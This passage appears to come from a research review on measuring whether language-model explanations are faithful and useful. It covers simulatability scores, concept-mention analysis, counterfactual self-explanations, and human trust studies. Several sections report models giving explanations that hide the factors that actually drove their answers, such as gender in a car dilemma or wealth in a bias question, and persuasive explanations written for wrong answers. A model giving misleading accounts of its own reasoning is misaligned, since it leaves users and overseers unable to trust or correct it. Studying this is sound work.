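Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed the labels and found that much of the automatic metrics' apparent accuracy came from tracking whether the answer was right. Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain, labelling the one with a wrong answer as unfaithful is correct 70% of the time. The automatic metrics they tried did no better, and only a prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, beat it, at 78%.

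They then looked at right and wrong answers separately. Among right answers, the three best metrics succeeded 63% to 67% of the time, but two of them, including the graded version of necessity, did so only when a high score counted against the chain. The third mostly reflected the chain's length. Among wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance, though the margins of error don't rule out a small effect. The judge also did worse on wrong answers, at 68% versus 83% on right ones.

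Users most need a reliable warning when an answer is wrong, but it is unclear how many of the unfaithful chains came with wrong answers. The share is 69% in the released data but 52% (204 of 389) in the original paper's counts. The release's documentation also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, and the maintainers did not correct this until July 2026. Anyone who had followed the documentation would have reversed the conclusions about right and wrong answers.

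The metrics' failure on wrong answers may be partly due to the labels. The annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, and it must be hard to tell from the text whether a mistaken reasoning chain faithfully describes how the model went wrong. If the labels for these answers were mostly guesses, no metric could predict them reliably.

One result suggests that the human labels are more than guesses. Angdembay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal states as the model reread its own chains. Among wrong answers, the classifier picked out the unfaithful chain 67% of the time on examples it hadn't seen, while a classifier trained on the text alone did no better than chance. They found no reliable signal in Qwen and had only 144 chains from Llama, so this is thin evidence that the human labels match something in the model.

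## Explanations scored by how well they predict the model's other answers

An explanation usually implies how the model will answer other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Researchers can check this by asking it about penguins. They don't need to know how the model reached its first answer, or ask people to judge that from the text.

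In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this property counterfactual simulatability. They had language models write new questions related to each explanation. People then worked out which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's actual answers. Generality measures how varied the questions are.

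In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation is coherent and sounds well informed, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

On StrategyQA, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, with little difference between chains of thought and explanations written after the answer. Precision had almost no correlation with people's plausibility ratings (0.012), although those ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. Each precision score came from only about five or six questions, so noise could hide a modest link. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that training models to write explanations people like would make those explanations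 more predictive.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret on its own, because the questions have yes-or-no answers and a reader might have predicted many of them without the explanation.

### Measuring the gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much an explanation helps in predicting a model's other answers. The model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the first model will answer the new one. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it.

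The plain gain is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions. But a predictor that is already right 80% of the time can improve by at most 20 points, while one that is right 60% of the time can improve by 40. Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement to get the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

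- From 0.80 to 0.86: 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30
- From 0.60 to 0.66: 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15

In both cases, the explanations produce six more correct predictions per 100. In the first, this removes six of 20 errors, and in the second, six of 40. These are net figures, so explanations that corrected ten errors and caused four new ones would score the same. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no net benefit, and a negative score means the explanations caused more errors than they corrected.

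The researchers tested 18 models with five predictors on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The tasks include predicting heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income and whether an employee will leave. In six of the datasets, each question describes one record, and the new question describes another record that differs in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Using existing records avoids the odd sentences that random word insertions can produce.

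The employee data are synthetic, and a program generated the scenarios in the seventh dataset, Moral Machines, which are about whom a self-driving car should spare.

### What the explanations added

Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The table shows seven of the models, with accuracy and NSG as percentages and the gain in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG |
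|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro's explanations added more correct predictions than Claude Opus 4.5's, but the two have the same NSG because Opus was easier to predict without explanations.

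NSG rose with every step up in size among the six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend with size among the proprietary ones. The highest score went to a Gemma model with just 4 billion parameters. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more time to reason made little or no difference.

The averages combine tasks with very different scores. NSG was 43% on the diabetes questions but only 6% on Moral Machines, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%.

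In about 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. But their definition doesn't require that any predictor was right before reading the explanation, so some may only have failed to correct existing errors.

One example is GPT-5.2's answer to a moral dilemma. A car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians, who deserve particular protection. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the four men. Its choice spared the women both times, but its original explanation didn't mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave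 a similar explanation for the first.

Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, though two models are less likely to reverse in the same way by chance. Chance doesn't explain most of the errors. Mayne and colleagues sampled repeated answers from Qwen 3 32B and estimated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78%, compared with the 36% they measured.

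The gender example also isn't part of a general pattern of hidden bias. On the income questions, explanations were more often highly misleading when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did.

### How much depends on whose explanation it is

An explanation could improve prediction without describing the model's reasons. Predictors tended to expect models to change their answers too often. When a model had kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a different one 17–39% of the time without the explanation and 12–20% with it. The explanation may have reduced these errors simply because a detailed argument for the first answer made that answer seem more settled.

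This effect could account for the whole gain for some predictors. With Qwen3-32B as the predictor, explanations reduced these false alarms by 18.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 11.9 points. If the models kept their answers in more than 65% of pairs, which seems plausible when so few features differ, the drop in false alarms alone would add more than 11.9 points to accuracy. In that case, the explanations must have made this predictor worse at noticing when an answer did change. Reporting accuracy separately for changed and unchanged answers would show whether this happened.

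Mayne and colleagues also tested whether any reasonable explanation would help. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the replacement came from a stronger model.

One example shows how a model's own explanation can be better than another model's for predicting its answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited her low salary and junior position given her age and education. In the new question, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's new answer right when they read its own explanation and wrong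 when they read the other's.

But the outside explanations still had an NSG of 28–33%, about nine-tenths of that of the models' own explanations. This shared benefit may still partly reflect the models' reasons, because models that learned from similar text may weigh a patient's symptoms similarly, and one model's explanation could then be roughly true of another. But only the remaining tenth is evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

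Even that result need not involve a model observing its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge in a summary of the work that models may just have learned facts about their own behaviour in training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested for such self-knowledge differently, by training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself. This test used yes-or-no predictions instead of written explanations, so the two results don't directly conflict.

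### Do older tests lose their signal?

Mayne and colleagues argue that researchers need a measure like NSG because the older tests depend on weaknesses that disappear as models improve. The hint test can detect an unfaithful explanation only if the hint changes the answer. Hints change newer models' answers less often, and Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tests that look for reasoning errors have the same problem, since better models make fewer errors. NSG requires only that a model's answers depend on the facts in the question, which should remain true of any useful model.

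This is a good argument for having another test, but the signal hasn't vanished everywhere. In *Lie to Me*, also from 2026, hints still changed thousands of answers. The argument also doesn't show that NSG will stay comparable over time, because the score depends on the predictors too. Pooled across the models, the published accuracies imply an NSG of 33–36% with the three weaker predictors and 23–24% with the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The samples differ, since the stronger predictors made about a sixth as many predictions. But the stronger predictors could also predict more from the question and answer alone, which left less for the explanation to add. If researchers upgrade their predictors, NSG could fall even if the explanations stay the same.

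### The choice of new questions

Suppose a model chooses a steel spoon because it is the only hard object on the list, but explains its choice by saying that metal conducts heat. If a new question replaces steel with copper, the model will choose the spoon again, as its explanation predicts, so the false explanation scores well. A question with a wooden spoon would show that the explanation is false, because the model would still choose the spoon for its hardness, which the explanation doesn't predict.

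Successful prediction is therefore evidence about the criteria a model applies to the cases tested, but many internal processes could apply the same criteria. Mayne and colleagues set out to measure explanatory faithfulness, so they don't claim that the explanation caused the answer. Faithfulness is usually defined in terms of the internal process, however, and their results support a narrower conclusion.

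Existing records can also make it harder to tell which of two criteria a model uses. Age and menopause tend to go together in breast cancer patients, so a dataset contains few pairs of patients who differ in only one. If a model relies on menopause but cites age, its explanation will still usually lead to correct predictions. Changing two features at once creates another problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married and a low income for a divorced Black woman. Its first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left something out, but this pair of cases doesn't show which of the two mattered.

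The size of the effect also varies with the questions. NSG fell as the researchers allowed more features to differ. On questions about social stereotypes, with new versions written by a language model, Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%, compared with about 35% each in the main experiment.

All the main tasks have two possible answers, so a predictor that expects the answer to change also knows what the new answer will be. Open-ended behaviour is harder to predict. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to prompts from real conversations, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in one of 30.

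They trained two models to explain such behaviour in their own words and tested whether the explanations helped other models predict the effect of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also note that the training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only two on more general benchmark questions. Good results on one kind of new question may therefore be a poor guide to results on another.

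### Which concepts matter and which the model mentions

NSG shows that an explanation misled the predictors, but not which omission was responsible. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method that can identify it. A language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a person's age or job, and rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed. The researchers sample 50 responses to each version and calculate two numbers for each concept:

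- Its effect, which is how far the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing shifts).
- Its mention rate, which is how often the explanations present it as a reason for the answer.

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across the concepts in a question. Siegel and colleagues use the same idea for single inserted words.

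One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must answer which man is incompetent, or that it can't tell.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mention rate | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
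| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell because the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, so that detail had evidently contributed to its refusal to choose. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers.

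GPT-4o scored −0.34 on this question and GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, even though GPT-3.5's explanations hardly ever mentioned wealth either. With only three concepts, one good match can produce a high score despite a serious omission. GPT-4o's published score is less extreme than the plain correlation of −0.50 because the statistical model combines information across questions. This makes sense with so few concepts, but it also makes each score depend on the rest of the dataset.

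Across 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The 90% intervals overlap heavily (GPT-3.5's runs from 0.42 to 1.00), so the scores are weak evidence for this ranking. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case, the patient's mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answers more than any other concept, but it never appeared in Claude's explanations.

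Mayne and colleagues object that changing one concept at a time misses interactions between concepts and can produce impossible cases. When they applied the method to their cancer data, it created a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts are a problem.

The two methods can also score the same explanation differently. A model might cite a patient's old age as a sign of high risk when it actually treats older patients as lower risk. The concept score would count age as correctly mentioned, but the explanation would mislead a predictor. An explanation that omits race could still have a good NSG if race rarely changed between the paired questions. The concept method seems more useful for auditing a hiring model, because it can test race specifically and show how often the explanations omit it.

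### Asking the model what would change its answer

Researchers can also ask the model to write the new case itself. In a self-generated counterfactual explanation, the model makes a small edit to the input that is meant to change its answer. The researchers then give it the edited input. The explanation counts as faithful if the answer changes, so a high rate of changed answers is good on this test.

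Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and pairs of sentences from e-SNLI. Larger models did better, and their flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. They also made a larger share of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence for the original answer.

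This test may partly measure writing ability. A model that has classified a review as positive must write a similar review that it will classify as negative, and changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" is usually enough. A capable model could make this edit without any particular information about how it classified the original. The changed label also doesn't show that the edit was the smallest possible, so it is weak evidence of where the model's boundary between positive and negative lies.

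One prompt asked the models to identify the key reasons for their answer before making the edit. The edits became smaller and matched the human evidence better, but they changed the answer less often. So an explanation can look more sensible to a person while predicting the model's answers less well. Results also vary with the form of explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports that on sentiment classification, the most faithful form was counterfactual edits for Llama 2 and lists of important words for Mistral.

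### One comparison, two names

Yeo et al. (2024) and Mayne et al. (2026) both measure how much better another model predicts answers when it has explanations, which Yeo et al. call utility and Mayne et al. call faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a comparison much like Mayne et al.'s, with people as well as language models making the predictions, and treats it as a measure of usefulness.

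The 2024 and 2026 measurements differ in three ways. Yeo and colleagues trained a student model on the explanations, while Mayne and colleagues' predictors read them in the prompt. The student apparently predicted the correct answer, while the predictors predicted the explained model's own answer, right or wrong. Each explanation the student saw was about the question it had to answer, but the predictors were tested on a different question from the one explained. The leakage-adjusted score from Hase and colleagues shares a feature with each, because its observer predicts the model's own answer, but to the question that was explained.

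Because of these differences, an explanation can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model chooses cotton candy for the heat question because it has wrongly learned that sugar conducts heat, its honest explanation lowers the utility score. But a predictor that reads the explanation can correctly guess that the model will also choose a sugar cube over a steel fork, so it raises NSG. If another model picks the steel spoon for being the odd one out but explains conductivity correctly, its explanation is good for the student but may mislead the predictor.

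Training the predictor can affect the results even when the prediction target stays the same. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared an untrained predictor with a trained student, both predicting a model's answers to new questions about a passage. For chains of thought, the two methods' results broadly agreed on where explanations helped most. For explanations that listed the most influential sentences or words, the results agreed weakly or disagreed. Each comparison used only three models and two closely related accuracy measures, so the correlations between the methods' results are very uncertain.

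Chains of thought helped the untrained predictor by far the most, raising its exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for explanations written after the answer. Some of that gain may come from leakage. In one published example, the model already writes in its chain of thought that the passage doesn't mention the office in the new question, which nearly reveals its response that the question has no answer.

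## Usefulness to a student model and usefulness to a person

Yeo and colleagues measured utility with a small student model, T5, as a stand-in for people. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested the same kinds of reasoning text on both student models and people. The kind of text that usually produced the best student models got the lowest ratings from people.

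### Four kinds of reasoning text

The questions came from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that overlap in time. In one of them, a list of facts includes that Morus Hasratyan worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The question is which other employer Hasratyan had while at the university, and the answer is the museum. The researchers prepared four kinds of text to accompany the answers:

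- R1 traces: the raw reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, kept only where its answer was right.
- Summaries: shorter versions of those traces, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- Explanations: GPT-4o-mini's account of the reasoning, written after the answer.
- Program-written traces: a fixed template that names the time relation ("during") and the fact that settles the question. These are correct by construction.

The student models were four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained separately on four kinds of reasoning trace. R1 traces produced the most accurate student for every model except Qwen3-8B. Program-written traces produced the least accurate students.

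The researchers also recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of text. Each person read five questions with the answer and the reasoning, rated the reasoning from 1 to 5, and then rated how demanding the whole task was.

| Statement or question | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program-written traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| It helped me understand why the model concluded this | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
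| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It is consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? (low is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning traces to improve models and produce explanations for users separately.

### What the readers rated

R1 traces scored significantly lower than each other kind on every quality. For mental demand, they differed significantly only from the program-written traces, though the gaps from the summaries and explanations also look large.

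The paper describes its published ratings as medians, but the median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.48, so they are presumably averages. The mental demand figure can't be an average either, because single whole-number ratings from 25 people can't average 4.65. The tests for effort and frustration also have oddly different p-values (0.00013 and 0.013) for almost identical test statistics (176 and 176.5). R1 traces were probably still rated lowest, but the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

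The researchers use the two statements about gaps and facts to measure "faithfulness". Readers can't see how a model reached its answer, so these ratings measure plausibility. The highest ratings went to text that a program had generated from a template, and such text can't be a record of any model's reasoning.

The ratings also don't measure whether the text helped anyone, since the participants already had the answer and only had to judge the reasoning. One line of the passage is usually enough to answer a CoTemp question, so a long deliberation is mostly a burden. Readers might want a longer one on a hard problem. The researchers chose questions that lay people could answer, and they suggest testing experts on mathematics or code.

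The cause of the mismatch is also unclear, because the comparison covers only one dataset and four kinds of text. Length could explain it, since a long trace gives a student model more to imitate but takes a person more effort to read.

### Right answers with invalid reasoning

A student model can also gain from text that is wrong. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on traces that named the wrong time relation and the wrong fact but ended in the right answer. Qwen3-1.7B trained on these traces answered 63.9% of CoTemp QA questions correctly, compared with 52.9% after training on correct traces and 60.3% after training on answers alone.

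But wrong traces weren't reliably better. On MARCO, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the same model answered 20.3% correctly with wrong traces and 26.3% with correct ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama did slightly better with correct traces even on CoTemp QA. Across all seven comparisons, results with correct traces ranged from 11 points worse to 8 points better than with wrong ones.

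School mathematics allows a stricter check. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a set of synthetic word problems for which a program can identify the quantities each step should use. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). A valid trace adds the glands to the ilea to get the organs per manatee. A trace that adds the *manatees* to the ilea is invalid, but checking only the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because both the total and the final answer are still correct.

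The researchers trained small models from scratch on valid traces only, using problems with up to 15 operations. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with invalid traces, compared with 31.6% (750 of 2,376) on the hardest test problems, which had 23 operations.

That figure combines different faults. In 352 of the 750 cases, the checking program couldn't parse the trace. Another 384 traces passed every check of form and arithmetic but didn't match the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. These traces are the most likely to mislead a reader, and they accompany about 16% of the correct answers. Some correct answers may also be lucky, because the problems use arithmetic modulo 23, which leaves only 23 possible answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

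Puduppully and colleagues also damaged the training traces. When they shuffled the words in the first 10% of the sentences, the model wrote no valid traces, yet it got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces. With 30% of the sentences shuffled this way, it still got 75% of the problems with 15 operations right, while a model trained without traces got 25%. So text can be very useful to a student model even when part of it is unreadable. But a model trained on traces from unrelated problems did worse than one trained without traces, getting 82% of the easier problems right compared with 88%.

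An invalid trace can still be faithful. If a model actually added manatees to ilea and wrote that down, it accurately reported a bad derivation. The researchers say they didn't measure faithfulness. Their models also have only 124 million parameters, so the rates won't transfer to current systems. The trend is still a good reason not to assume that a model that reasons soundly on familiar problems will do so on harder ones.

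### Explanations that carry over to other models

A model can use another model's reasoning without training, by reading it in the prompt. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* with five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced each model's own chain of thought with a shared one, from which another model had deleted any statement of the final answer.

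On MedCalc-Bench, where the task is to calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes, agreement between the models rose from 25% to 66%. On a task of inferring an instruction from examples, it rose from 54% to 62%.

Much of the agreement on MedCalc-Bench was on wrong answers. The models averaged at most 40% accuracy with any shared reasoning text, so two models can both have been right at most 40% of the time, and at least 26 of the 66 percentage points of agreement must be shared errors. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the model that wrote the reasoning. Reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B raised OpenThinker-7B's accuracy from 24% to 44%, while reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 43% to 24%.

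Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate four versions of the reasoning. The versions that produced more agreement among models got higher ratings. This seems to conflict with Bhambri and colleagues' finding that raters least liked the text that worked best for training. But each comparison covers only four kinds of text, and learning to write traces is different from reading them. Pal and colleagues' four versions also led to almost the same accuracy (38% to 40%), so the ratings can't show whether people prefer reasoning that leads models to right answers.

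### Helping people answer questions

Utility to people is easier to judge from what they do. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had people answer a question, read a model's explanation and answer again. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The researchers classed an explanation as "useful" if the answer went from wrong to right, "not useful" if the final answer was wrong, and "unsure" if the answer was right both times. The target was the correct answer, whereas the tests by Mayne and colleagues used the model's own answer.

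| Dataset | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |

The share of useful explanations is low partly because, by definition, an explanation can't be useful to people who already knew the answer. Excluding the "unsure" cases, 34% were useful on StrategyQA and 22% on OpenBookQA. The "not useful" category also combines explanations that misled people with ones that didn't help. The study had no group that answered twice without seeing an explanation, so some of the improvements may have come from people reconsidering their answers.

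People, like student models, can get the right answer from a false explanation. When asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, one model gave an explanation that put the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and wrongly gave Capone's birth year as 1888. The explanation counted as useful because readers switched to the correct answer, "yes". The explanations came from GPT-3 and two T5 models, which are now very old, but this problem with the measure is a lasting one.

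The correctness of the model's answer had almost no association with the usefulness of its explanation (0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1). Joshi and colleagues therefore tried a different test, asking people new questions related to the original. One original question is whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and the explanation gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. A related question is whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. The answer changes from "yes" to "no", so a reader who had learned only the "yes" would get it wrong.

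Useful explanations helped people answer related questions, while the others could mislead them. The researchers used this to create an automatic score, GEN-U, which measures how well an explanation helps a language model answer such questions. Training a model to score higher on GEN-U produced 2% more useful explanations and 4% fewer misleading ones. The gain is small, and GEN-U again substitutes a model for the person, although it tracked human utility better than the model's accuracy did.

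### Helping people reject wrong answers

People often use explanations to decide whether to accept an answer they couldn't have worked out themselves. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses the term "error verifiability" for how well an explanation helps someone judge whether an answer is correct. Explanations that make every answer more convincing do badly on this criterion, even if people like them.

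*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested it on hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each condition had 25 participants.

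| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| R1 trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues found that reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. "False trust", their term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3%). These results don't support their conclusions that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct and that only the two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

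Two-sided explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

The participants also rated how well each text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. R1 traces again got the lowest ratings, with 56.5% rated helpful, compared with 83.0% of the one-sided arguments. Yet people who saw the traces judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, tied for the best result, while those who saw the one-sided arguments judged 58.3% correctly. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they didn't find it helpful. Low ratings like those Bhambri and colleagues collected are therefore weak evidence that raw traces are useless to people.

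Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who also saw the model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. They followed more of its correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). The gain is large, but the exact sizes are uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

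The same researchers found no such gain on visual puzzles. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when the explanation was added, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which 320 people predicted someone's income level or whether a student would pass. Adding explanations to GPT-4o's predictions didn't significantly change participants' accuracy, but it made them follow the predictions more often, both when the predictions were right and when they were wrong. The researchers had expected more persuasive wording to lower accuracy, but it didn't reliably do so.

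These differences may arise because some explanations are easier for readers to check than others. In an LSAT question, a reader can compare each step of the argument with the text on the page. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check, and a few facts about a student can't settle whether that student passed. None of these experiments tested this idea directly. To test it, researchers could give people explanations of the same answers, varying only how easy the explanations are to check.

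### Persuading people of wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) deliberately produced convincing explanations for wrong answers. Each of their 205 participants saw 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones, all with explanations, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones when people said they based their rating on the explanation, and 4.47 and 5.76 when they said they relied on their own knowledge.

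Fan and colleagues first removed the explanations that a language model judged least trustworthy, so the remaining ones were probably more persuasive than usual. They also had no condition without explanations, so they couldn't measure how much trust the explanations added. But they found that people who went by the explanation trusted right and wrong answers almost equally.

Explanations can also affect people who need no help. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. The two figures in each cell are for questions about social situations and about general common sense.

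| Explanation | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 / 4.35 | 2.34 / 2.41 | 1.76 / 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 / 3.91 | 2.81 / 2.86 | 1.03 / 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 / 3.28 | 1.85 / 1.96 | 0.87 / 1.32 |
| For and against | 3.36 / 3.70 | 2.39 / 2.24 | 0.97 / 1.46 |

Every kind of explanation narrowed the gap in rated plausibility between right and wrong answers. Surprisingly, arguments for a right answer made it seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt an obvious answer when someone argues for it. The ratings without explanations came from an earlier study, so part of the change may be due to differences between the two groups of raters.

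Two-sided explanations narrowed the gap here, whereas the exam participants, who had little knowledge of their own, did somewhat better with them. People mostly know the answers to common-sense questions already, so a fluent argument against the right answer can only make them doubt it.

### Judging explanations by the decisions they support

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should judge explanations by their "actionability" as well as their plausibility and faithfulness. By this they mean how well explanations help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest comparing people's decisions with and without explanations, and measuring accuracy, calibration, time and workload. The exam, LSAT and income experiments already do part of this. The proposal is a good corrective to ratings, which can favour explanations that don't help people judge answers any better.

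It comes with the strong condition that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as faithful accounts of its reasoning. For instance, a model might present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

These two positions are hard to reconcile unless the condition applies only to some decisions. A doctor who can check the evidence for a diagnosis needs that evidence to be sound, and it matters much less whether it determined the model's answer. But if a loan refusal letter cites the applicant's savings when the model relied on their postcode, saving more money won't help them. A developer trying to fix a biased model also needs to know what the model relied on. The condition seems right for decisions about the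 model itself, or about how to get a different result from it.

The decision experiments described here didn't measure whether the explanations were faithful, so they can't test this condition. A direct test could use planted reasons, as Zaman and Srivastava did to check faithfulness metrics. One group would see the true reason for a refusal, and another would see a false but equally plausible one. Each group would then revise the application and resubmit it. If the condition is right, people who saw the true reason should succeed more often.
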